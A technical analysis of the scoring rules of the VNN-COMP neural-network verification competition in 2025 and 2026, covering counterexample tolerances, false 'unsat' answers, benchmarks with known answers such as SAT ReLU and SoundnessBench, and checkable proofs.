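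Robustness is also a stricter requirement than the definition Szász and colleagues proposed, under which a violation on any one possible machine is enough. Such a violation may well matter to an engineer, but it is much weaker evidence that another tool's proof is wrong.

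## 2026: exact input checks and a separate class for borderline counterexamples

The 2026 edition went back to a single ranking. A reported input now had to meet its constraints exactly, while the network's output could violate its constraints by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needed this tolerance still earned full points, but it didn't count against tools that had answered unsat.

The organisers settled the year's rules between March and May, partly in a public discussion on GitHub. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced a rules meeting for 2 April and final rules for 1 May, two months before the organisers planned to start running the tools. Wu had invited comments on the double scoring in November 2025, but nobody had replied on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, by early March. Ladner and colleagues describe the new check in their report on the results,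 but don't say whether the teams knew its details before they submitted their tools.

### The rule step by step

When a tool answers sat, the organisers go through these steps:

1. Read the input from the counterexample file. If the file is missing, the answer is incorrect.
2. Compare the input with the input constraints. If it misses any of them, by however little, the answer is incorrect.
3. Run the network on the input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0 under Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine that the tool's authors chose.
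4. Compare the resulting outputs with the output constraints. If they meet the constraints exactly, the counterexample is CORRECT.
5. If they meet the constraints only within an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE.
6. If they miss by more than that, the answer is incorrect.

A counterexample earns 10 points whether it is classed as CORRECT or CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. A CORRECT counterexample also makes every unsat answer on the instance incorrect, and each incorrect answer loses 150 points. If the counterexample is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, the unsat answers keep their credit.

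This example uses the small classifier with the ±0.2 box, where x₀ runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and x₁ from 0.2 to 0.6. One tool returns sat, and a rival incorrectly returns unsat. The table gives four inputs that the first tool might report.

| Reported input | In the box? | Margin | Class | Points for sat | Rival's points for unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.58) | yes | +0.06 | CORRECT | +10 | −150 |
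| (0.55, 0.54999) | yes | −0.00001 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | +10 | +10 |
| (0.55, 0.549) | yes | −0.001 | incorrect | −150 | +10 |
| (0.4999999, 0.58) | no | +0.08 | incorrect | −150 | +10 |

At (0.4999999, 0.58), class 1 wins by a wide margin, but x₀ is 10⁻⁷ below its lower bound, so the tool loses 150 points. The rival tool is wrong in all four rows but is penalized only when the first tool reports (0.52, 0.58).

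### Why inputs and outputs get different treatment

Ladner and colleagues object to the old tolerance because it could widen the region of allowed inputs. This changes the problem, as in the earlier example of a network with a slope of 1,000. One verifier can then correctly prove the property on the original region while another correctly refutes it on the wider one.

They kept a tolerance on the outputs so that a mathematically valid counterexample wouldn't fail just because the verifier and ONNX Runtime round differently.

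The exact input check seems fair, since a tool can make the same comparison before reporting a counterexample. However, Ladner and colleagues don't say how the checking program reads the bounds, which can determine whether it accepts a counterexample with a 32-bit input on a bound such as 0.1. VNN-LIB 2.0 settles this for inputs declared as float32, but version 1.0 doesn't, and every main-track benchmark also came in version 1.0.

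The argument for the output tolerance is weaker than it was in 2025, when a tool couldn't predict what output the network would give for its input on the organisers' machine. In 2026 the organisers used published software versions and the CPU of the tool's own machine. Schlögl and colleagues found that a given CPU gives the same output on every run, so a tool could install the same software, run the network once and get almost exactly the organisers' result. If the margin was negative, it could keep searching.

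That only works if the teams knew the versions in advance. If they did, the tolerance mainly helps tools that skip this test, and the organisers could have made it much smaller.

### Contradictory answers can still both earn points

Ladner and colleagues criticise the earlier rules because two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Under the new rule this can still happen.

In the box of ±0.14999, class 0 always has the highest score, so the correct answer is unsat. The input (0.55002, 0.54998) lies in the box and falls short of a violation by 4 × 10⁻⁵. A tool that wrongly answers sat and reports this input gets 10 points, the same as a tool that proves the property.

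The rule therefore protects a tool with a correct proof, which would have lost 150 points if the near miss had counted as evidence. But it also rewards a tool for claiming a violation that doesn't exist. A tool that can't prove a property could search for an input within 10⁻⁴ of a violation and answer sat without risk, as long as it runs the reference software first.

The description of the rule is not entirely clear about how many points a borderline counterexample earns. Ladner and colleagues write that only CORRECT counterexamples received "the regular score", but also that borderline ones received "full points", which they explain as meaning no penalty. The results suggest that both classes earn 10 points.

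The evidence comes from the extended track, on a benchmark called adaptive-cruise-control-non-linear, which has 50 instances.

| Tool | Credited unsat answers | Credited sat answers | Incorrect results | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 0 | 500 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 0 | 490 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 0 | 490 |

α,β-CROWN got credit on all 50 instances, with 16 sat answers. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, got credit for 17. At least one of these must be on an instance where α,β-CROWN got credit for unsat, and the same is true of PyRAT.

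α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if a tool had reported a strictly valid counterexample on that instance, and any tool that reported an invalid one would have lost 150 points itself. No tool lost points, so unless the scoring program made a mistake, both Vibecheck and PyRAT reported borderline counterexamples. Each tool's total of 490 equals 10 points for each of 49 credited answers, with no points deducted for the borderline one.

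This instance may have decided first place in the extended track, which α,β-CROWN won with 600.0 points to Vibecheck's 574.0. Suppose that it was the only disputed instance and that one of the two counterexamples had been strictly valid. α,β-CROWN would then have had

49 × 10 − 150 = 340 points

on the benchmark. The best total would have been 490, so its benchmark score would have dropped from 100 to 69.4 and its track score to 569.4. Vibecheck's track score would have risen to 576.0, enough to win.

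No other benchmark in 2026 has totals that force such an overlap, because the largest number of credited unsat answers and the largest number of credited sat answers never add up to more than the number of instances. The totals could still hide some contradictions, but these were probably far rarer than in 2025, when the published counts imply about 400. One likely reason is that tools now had to report inputs that met every bound exactly. The summary tables combine both accepted classes in one column, so they don't show how many counterexamples needed the tolerance.

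### False unsat answers that escape

Under the new rule, a false unsat answer is not penalized if every counterexample that other tools report is borderline. The tools may have stopped searching too early, as with (0.55, 0.54999) in the example above, or no clearer counterexample may exist, as in the earlier box of ±0.1500001. If rounding in the reference execution turns such a small lead into a deficit, the correct sat answer and the false unsat answer both earn 10 points.

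This is a drawback because nearly all the disputed unsat answers of 2025 were probably wrong, and the new rule would have let them stand when the counterexample was borderline.

Both classes earn the same points, so a tool that has found a borderline counterexample has little reason to look for a strict one. It would benefit only indirectly, because a strict counterexample lowers the score of each rival that answered unsat by 160 points. Giving borderline counterexamples 0 points would give tools a direct reason to keep searching. A tool would then get nothing on an instance whose only counterexamples are borderline, but such instances are probably rare, and losing 10 points is much less serious than losing 150.

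The rule also protects a correct proof only if the reference execution falls on the right side of the boundary. Suppose that the exact margin of an input is −2 × 10⁻⁷ and that no other input in the region has a larger margin, so the property holds. If the reference execution gives +3 × 10⁻⁷, the counterexample is CORRECT, and a verifier with a correct proof over the real numbers loses 150 points. If it gives −3 × 10⁻⁷, the verifier keeps its 10 points.

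Rounding can push a margin in either direction, so a more consistent rule would also treat small positive margins as borderline. For example, only a margin above +10⁻⁶ might count as proof that another tool's unsat answer is wrong. More false unsat answers would then go unpenalized, which is a good reason to keep the borderline range narrow.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded and may differ from the real-number result that many verifiers analyze. They write that using the same software and tolerance for every check makes the verdicts reproducible but "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases.

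### The same 10⁻⁴ for every network

An absolute tolerance does not scale with the size of a network's outputs. The next table compares 10⁻⁴ with the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, which is the smallest difference that rounding can produce at each size.

| Size of the scores | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Steps that fit into 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 859,000 |
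| 0.7 | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1,680 |
| 100 | about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 |
| 5,000 | about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

For scores of around 0.7, the tolerance covers far more than ordinary rounding. For scores of around 0.001, it is a tenth of the score, so an input where class 0 leads 0.00100 to 0.00091 would still be CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. Above 1,024, two unequal scores differ by at least about 0.00012, so the tolerance is useless because even a disagreement in the last binary digit exceeds it.

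Scaling a classifier's scores shows the problem most clearly. If the final layer of the small classifier multiplies both scores by 1,000, the network still picks the same class for every image and has the same counterexamples. But the gap at the near miss (0.55002, 0.54998) grows from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.04, so reporting it now loses 150 points instead of earning 10.

Adding a relative part to the tolerance, so that it grew with the size of the scores, would avoid this.

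The new value is also a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ used in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues don't explain the choice. A large tolerance does less harm in 2026, when it can at most give a tool 10 undeserved points, than it would have in 2025, when it could have caused correct proofs to be counted as errors.

### One set of software versions, two kinds of processor

The software was the same for every tool, but the three tools that ran without a GPU (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) had Intel processors, and the other ten had AMD processors. As the image between "shirt" and "coat" showed, the two makes can give different results.

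So if nnenum and PyRAT reported exactly the same input, nnenum's counterexample could be classed as CORRECT and PyRAT's only as CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. A third tool that had answered unsat would then lose 150 points because of the machine chosen for nnenum.

The organisers could avoid this by checking every counterexample on one type of machine. This would take little compute, since each check is a single run of the network, but tools running on the other type could no longer repeat the check. The organisers could also run each counterexample on both types and count it against other tools only if it is strictly valid on both. This would also partly protect the correct proof in the example with a margin of +3 × 10⁻⁷.

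In 2026 the organisers also published the competition platform. A team can install it on its own server and run its tool in a container, a packaged software environment that mimics the run at Amazon. This should help teams find installation problems and broken output files before they submit. It can't guarantee the same verdict on a borderline counterexample, because the container uses the server's own processor, which may differ from the one at Amazon.

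### The incorrect results

In the regular track, the organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safenlp |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safenlp, 8 on soundnessbench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safenlp, 2 on malbeware, 1 on ACAS Xu, 1 on cersyve |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat-relu |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist-shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
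| SobolBox | 2 | cgan |
| CORA | 1 | sat-relu |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | soundnessbench |

The other five tools had none. Ladner and colleagues call the category "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, and it combines errors of very different seriousness. A tool may have declared an unsafe network safe. It may have answered sat with an input that is far from violating the property, or with one that does violate it but lies a billionth outside the box. It may also have found a valid counterexample and failed to save it.

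Each of these carries a 150-point penalty, and the benchmark tables show only the total. In a typical case, ACT got credit on dist-shift for 64 unsat answers and 1 sat answer, and was wrong on the remaining 7 instances, where the accepted answer was sat. The table doesn't show whether ACT declared seven unsafe networks safe or reported seven invalid counterexamples, a difference that would matter to a user of the tool.

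The organisers have published the result files and scoring scripts, so it should be possible to count false unsat answers, missing files, inputs outside the region and outputs beyond the tolerance separately. Separate totals would make the table much more informative, even if the penalties stayed the same.

### Agate's invalid counterexamples

Agate accounts for 84 percent of the incorrect results. David Shriver, who entered it without an affiliation, describes it as an early version of a verifier that is still in progress. It runs an attack and a proof method in parallel. Shriver writes in the 2026 report that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid. He has since fixed the bug and extended the tool's tests.

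The results mostly support this explanation. Agate got credit for 254 unsat answers and no sat answers at all. On many benchmarks, its number of errors is equal or very close to the number of instances that other tools showed to be sat:

| Benchmark | Agate's incorrect results | Most sat answers credited to any tool |
|---|---|---|
| safenlp | 661 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 46 | 47 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 17 | 17 |
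| tllverifybench | 12 | 12 |
| dist-shift | 8 | 8 |
| cersyve | 6 | 6 |

Agate probably found real violations on nearly all of these instances and then spoiled the inputs on the way out.

That can't explain all of Agate's errors, however. Agate had one incorrect result on the nn4sys benchmark, where α,β-CROWN got credit for unsat on all 194 instances. It had 15 on ml4acopf, where α,β-CROWN had 62 unsat answers, 6 sat answers and one unsolved instance, so at least 8 of Agate's errors there were on instances with an accepted unsat answer. The same calculation gives at least 5 on cgan. Agate must therefore have answered sat on at least 14 instances where another tool answered unsat.

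Agate may have been wrong there. Shriver mentions that its specification parser didn't yet support strict inequalities, which might have caused some of the errors. It is also possible that Agate was right and the accepted unsat answer was false. The reference execution would have shown which answer was right if the file had been valid, but the bug made it invalid.

Agate came last with a final score of 0, but the penalties didn't affect its place. Without penalties for failed counterexamples, its 254 unsat answers would have given it about 80 points, far behind the next tool's 450.8. The size of the penalty mattered much more for NeuralSAT.

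### Did the exact input check decide third place?

NeuralSAT had 390 credited unsat answers and 573 credited sat answers on safenlp. Its 86 incorrect results there brought its total to

963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = −3,270,

which counts as 0. It finished fourth in the regular track with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. If the 86 answers had earned nothing instead of losing 150 points each, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safenlp and 1,814.7 overall, just enough for third place.

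Whether NeuralSAT deserved the penalties depends on what caused its errors. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 instances without an error, answering unsat on 418 and sat on 662. If they agree on every instance, at most 28 of NeuralSAT's errors were on unsat instances. The rest, at least 58, were on sat instances, where it either answered unsat or answered sat with a counterexample that failed the check.

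nnenum had 54 errors on the same benchmark, and they cut its safenlp score from a possible 77.9 to 2.9. In 2025 it had no incorrect results on any benchmark, under either tolerance. Its developers list lower memory use for convolutions and some support for residual connections, which let a layer's input skip ahead, as the main changes since then. The safenlp networks have neither.

The new input check is a plausible cause, since a counterexample slightly out of bounds could have passed under the old tolerance but would fail in 2026. Output rounding is much less likely, because the networks are so small and the organisers tolerated output errors of up to 10⁻⁴. The input check would also be consistent with the earlier suspicion that many of the disputed safenlp counterexamples of 2025 were just outside the allowed region.

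573 of NeuralSAT's counterexamples passed the exact check, which is some evidence against this explanation. If NeuralSAT regularly put many of a sentence's 30 input values on their bounds without rounding inwards, the check should have rejected nearly all its counterexamples. Perhaps most of them lay well inside the box, or perhaps the errors come from a bug unrelated to bounds.

If the inputs were only a rounding step outside their allowed bounds, a 150-point penalty for each one is harsh. The network probably violates its property, and moving the input back inside the bounds would usually have given a valid counterexample. But accepting the original input would bring back the input tolerance, and moving it before testing would require another tolerance to limit how far it can move. Giving 0 points for an input that narrowly misses its bounds would be a better compromise. It wouldn't reward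 the tool or count against another tool's proof, and in 2026 it could have changed who came third.

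## Wrong "safe" answers and benchmarks whose answer is known in advance

Since 2022, VNN-COMP has penalized a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 edition. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and Marabou answered unsat on all of it. No participant found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

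The other tools had little chance of exposing this, because the benchmark's designers had made it hard by removing the instances on which a strong attack found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

The same benchmark, with 200 instances, was used again in 2025, and again no tool reported a counterexample. A program that printed "unsat" every time would have earned 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN had the highest total, 1,250 points, so its benchmark score would have dropped from 100 to 62.5.

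The designers of cifar100 kept its 36 or so instances with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools. If other tools found all 36, the same program would end up with

164 × 10 − 36 × 150 = −3,760 points.

With the current point values, answering unsat every time stops paying once other tools can refute more than one instance in 16.

### How SobolBox arrives at unsat

SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on points spread evenly through the allowed region. It then takes the points with the most extreme outputs and moves them step by step to make those outputs more extreme. It uses the lowest and highest values it finds as its estimate of the output range. If that range contains no violation, it answers unsat.

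SobolBox's bounds on a network's output can be too narrow, whereas an ordinary verifier's bounds can be too wide but not too narrow, barring bugs and rounding. If a network's output reaches 0.06 and the specification defines a violation as y ≥ 0.05, the correct answer is sat. A verifier with an upper bound of 0.07 can't rule out a violation, so it has to keep working or answer "unknown". SobolBox answers unsat if the highest output it has found is 0.04.

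In the small classifier with a box of ±0.16, the counterexamples fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.02. The triangle covers 1/512 of the box, so 100 random points would all miss it about 82 percent of the time. With 30 inputs, as on safenlp, a violation that needs every input in the upper half of its range fills about a billionth of the box. Moving the best points helps a lot, but the search can get stuck on a local peak.

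Das admits that these unsat answers are unsound. In 2026 he added a separate mode for binary inputs that never answers unsat, because a random search can't prove that a property holds. The same objection applies to the main mode, which still answers unsat.

Like SobolBox, NNV does this. It has a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that offers only probabilistic guarantees. A guarantee that holds for 99.9 percent of inputs still allows a counterexample, so it doesn't justify answering unsat. NNV's developers don't say where they used the method in 2025, but it may explain the 19 disputed answers on cifar100. It may also explain NNV's 71 unsat answers on the YOLO benchmark, ten more than α,β-CROWN gave. Nobody reported a counterexample on that benchmark, so NNV came first.

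### What SobolBox's answers earned

The summary tables don't show how many of SobolBox's incorrect results in 2025 were unsat answers, so we can't use the tables alone to compare its results with the break-even limit of 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

| Assumption | Wrong unsat answers, zero tolerance | Wrong unsat answers, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Every incorrect result was an unsat answer | 55 of 1,177 (4.7%) | 437 of 1,177 (37.1%) |
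| As above, but leaving out sat-relu | 22 of 1,144 (1.9%) | 404 of 1,144 (35.3%) |

The assumption in the first row is doubtful. Half of the 100 sat-relu instances are unsat, yet SobolBox got no credit for unsat answers there and had 33 incorrect results. If those 33 were all unsat answers, SobolBox answered unsat on 33 sat instances and on none of the 50 unsat ones, which would be a strange coincidence. More likely, most of the 33 were sat answers with invalid counterexamples.

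Either way, the unsat answers gained points with zero tolerance and lost points with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the 10⁻⁶ tolerance, SobolBox's correct answers and penalties in the regular track add up to −54,980 points.

SobolBox's final score was still 529.0, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as 0. Nearly all the penalties were on safenlp. If SobolBox had answered "unknown" there instead of "unsat", its counterexamples would have given it a benchmark score of 19.9, so 403 incorrect results lowered its final score by only 19.9 points. On six other benchmarks, its "unsat" answers added about 329 points.

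Assuming that its errors outside sat-relu were all unsat answers, SobolBox would have scored about 220 without any unsat answers. Its unsat answers therefore more than doubled its score, even under the tolerance that counted over a third of them as wrong. SobolBox still finished last of seven tools, but a stronger tool could move up the ranking in the same way.

In 2026, either it was much more cautious or its improved search found more of the violations. Ladner and colleagues list 204 credited unsat answers and two incorrect results. The error rate is therefore at most 1 percent, but this includes only errors that were exposed, and borderline counterexamples no longer expose any.

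### SAT ReLU: logic formulas turned into networks

A benchmark can catch false unsat answers without help from other tools if its designer knows the right answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU (sat-relu in the results) for this purpose. He generated 50 satisfiable logic formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, then turned each into a network.

Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables and consists of clauses that must all be true. A clause such as "a or not b or c" is true if at least one of its three parts is true. The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and two outputs. The specification requires y₁ ≥ 1, meaning every clause is true, and y₂ ≤ 0, meaning every input is exactly 0 or 1.

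Manino's networks have one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable. The following construction fits those numbers, though his exact weights may differ. For the clause "a or not b or c", the neuron computes

max(1 − a − (1 − b) − c, 0),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons. For each variable x, two more neurons give

max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0),

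which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ adds this up over all the variables.

A formula with two variables shows why y₂ is necessary. The clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" can't all be true, because every true/false assignment makes one of them false. But at a = b = 0.5 all four clause neurons are 0, so y₁ is 1, and the input fails only because y₂ is also 1.

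With this construction, rounding is unlikely to turn an unsat instance into a sat one. An output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ lets the inputs differ from 0 or 1 by at most 10⁻⁴ in total. At least one clause neuron therefore stays above 0.9999, which keeps y₁ below 0.0001, far from 1.

The sat instances are more sensitive to numerical error. Since y₁ cannot exceed 1 and y₂ cannot fall below 0, every counterexample lies exactly on the boundary. A numerical solver might return 0.99999 for a variable that should be 1, which makes y₂ about 10⁻⁵. This would fail both 2025 criteria and count as borderline in 2026. The tool can avoid this by rounding every input to 0 or 1. The network then computes only with small whole numbers, which 32-bit arithmetic represents exactly, so every machine gets the same result.

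Under the rule suggested earlier, a counterexample could refute other tools only if its margin exceeded 10⁻⁶. No SAT ReLU counterexample would qualify, although every one can be exact. The organisers would have to exempt such benchmarks or use the known answers.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 unsat instances. So the benchmark mainly exposed errors in weaker tools. Testing on a network with a single hidden layer also can't reveal some kinds of bugs, such as those in the handling of convolutions.

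### SoundnessBench: networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues train networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance, while classifying everything nearby correctly. Ordinary attacks then fail to find these misclassified inputs, so a verifier has to start its proof procedure.

They start with random points that have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and randomly give each point one of two labels. Around each point they draw a box of ±0.2 or ±0.5. For half the points, they also choose a counterexample near a corner of the box, with every coordinate shifted by at least 98 percent of the maximum. The other points get no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every instance is sat.

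The training combines two goals. At the planted input, the network should prefer the wrong class, so the training minimises

max(0, score of the right class − score of the wrong class + 0.01).

This is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training then stops pushing the lead higher. Zhou and colleagues found that a much larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

The other goal is to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. In each round, an attack searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the training corrects them. Correcting one input tends to undo earlier corrections, so the training also reuses the attack inputs from up to 300 recent rounds. Afterwards, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks and discarded every instance where an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

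The lead of 0.01 is a training target, and the paper doesn't report the finished networks' actual leads. For two of the networks, it does give the average distance from the planted inputs to the nearest correctly classified point: 0.00026 per coordinate in a box of ±0.5, and 0.00073 in a box of ±0.2. These small distances make the counterexamples hard to hit. But if the leads are close to the target, they are about 100 times the 2026 output tolerance, so ordinary rounding shouldn't affect the counterexamples.

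### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, two of them in two modes and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. Three gave false unsat answers:

| Verifier | Type of network | False unsat answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 10 of 10 or 7 of 10, depending on the mode |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 of 10 or 4 of 10, depending on the mode |
| Marabou 2023 | tanh activation | 10 of 10 |
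| Marabou 2023 | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The counts cover only the networks on which the verifier failed. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could run the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer sit side by side without overlapping. In these networks they didn't, so the library's bounds were wrong, and it gave no warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Two leading verifiers had agreed on the same false answers, the kind of shared fault that could have misled the vote in 2021.

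Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, caused the errors, but the exact cause remains unknown. Marabou also did badly on this kind of network in the 2023 competition. Here the planted counterexamples proved its answers wrong, so no other tool had to find a counterexample.

Ordinary programming errors can produce false proofs on a whole class of networks at once, and no choice of tolerance would catch them. None of the causes that Zhou and colleagues identified involves rounding, though rounding can still be harmful.

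### SoundnessBench in the competition

The 2025 competition used different networks, with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample on all 50 instances, NeuralSAT on 30 and CORA on none.

The zero-tolerance ranking accepted 30 false unsat answers from NeuralSAT and CORA, so α,β-CROWN's counterexamples on the same instances must have failed the strict check. If the designers trained these networks with a similar target lead, output rounding is unlikely to explain the failures. Inputs slightly out of bounds are a more likely cause, as on safenlp, and here only one of the 12,000 inputs has to round the wrong way for a counterexample to fail.

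The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, which is a reason to be suspicious of the tool's perfect result. In the original tests, most verifiers found few or none of the planted inputs. However, the 2025 networks were different, and NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples even though its team hadn't designed those networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the regular track was on SoundnessBench. It would still be better if a team without a competing tool chose the planted inputs and kept them secret until after the runs.

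Using only sat instances also weakened the test, because any team that knew this could configure its tool never to return unsat on SoundnessBench. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and its description no longer says that all of them are sat.

### Known answers didn't decide the score

The 30 credited answers show that the organisers didn't use the known answers as ground truth in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues write that they "will explore" doing so in future competitions, and Ladner and colleagues repeat the sentence a year later.

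In 2025 the small tolerance happened to give the right verdicts on SoundnessBench because α,β-CROWN had found all 50 counterexamples. If no tool had found them, CORA and NeuralSAT would have kept their points under either tolerance. The current rules are therefore less likely to penalise a tool for missing a counterexample that is harder to find.

The organisers could fix this quite easily by asking each designer for a sealed list of instances with known answers and a counterexample for each sat instance. They would run the reference execution on those counterexamples before the competition. An unsat answer on one of these sat instances would then lose 150 points, whatever the other tools reported. Tools that answered sat would still have to supply a counterexample.

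Benchmarks should also have evidence for the answers they treat as known. Manino's formulas determine both safe and unsafe answers by construction, but SoundnessBench does this only for the half of its instances with planted counterexamples. Attacks found no counterexamples in the other half, which doesn't prove that none exist.

### Verdicts that leave the competition

Within the competition, a false unsat answer gives one tool a few undeserved points. It can do more damage if another benchmark reuses it as an expected answer, because other tools are then judged against it. Some of the expected answers in NeuroCodeBench, a collection of neural networks written as C programs for testing general software verifiers, come from the results of VNN-COMP 2022.

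A benchmark could inherit a wrong answer from the collins-rul-cnn instance on which α,β-CROWN failed to save its counterexample. Under the scoring rules, the accepted answer for that instance was unsat, although a counterexample exists. If a benchmark author copied that answer and scored tools as SV-COMP does, a tool that found the violation would lose 16 points for a false alarm, while a tool that wrongly reported a proof would earn 2. There is no evidence that NeuroCodeBench contains this instance.

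Translating a network into C can also change the correct answer, because the C program fixes the order and precision of the additions. Anyone can recheck a sat answer by running the C program on the old counterexample, but an unsat answer has no counterexample to run. Anyone who reuses these results should therefore record which tools gave each unsat answer and whether those tools share code.

### What a checkable proof would add

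A proof would let other people check an unsat answer without trusting the tool. For the small classifier with the box of ±0.1, the earlier calculation that x₀ − x₁ is at least 0.1 is already most of the proof. A checker only has to confirm each step, which it can do in exact fractions. In the box of ±0.15, the same calculation gives only x₀ − x₁ ≥ 0, which doesn't rule out a tie. If rounding gave a verifier a lower bound of 0.000000001, it would wrongly answer unsat, but the checker would reject its proof. The checker would also catch the pooling bug, as long as it read the network file with its own code instead of auto_LiRPA.

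For larger networks, the checker repeats this kind of calculation for every branch of the case tree. This can take a long time, and the exact fractions grow as the checker multiplies them. Isac and colleagues measured a modest slowdown in the verifier when it shortened proofs, which seems acceptable where a false unsat answer would otherwise go unnoticed.

Zhou and colleagues object that proof production works only for particular verifiers, whereas their benchmark can test any verifier. That is a fair reason to use both. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have published work with Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking proofs, so at least one leading competitor could probably supply them. The organisers could start by requiring a proof only when one tool answers unsat and no other tool solves the instance.

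Proofs wouldn't settle every dispute about rounding. As in the earlier example with an exact margin of −2 × 10⁻⁷, the organisers could receive both a correct proof and a counterexample that passes their check. They should accept the proof if the specification declares its numbers as real, but they have more reason to accept the counterexample if it declares them as float32.
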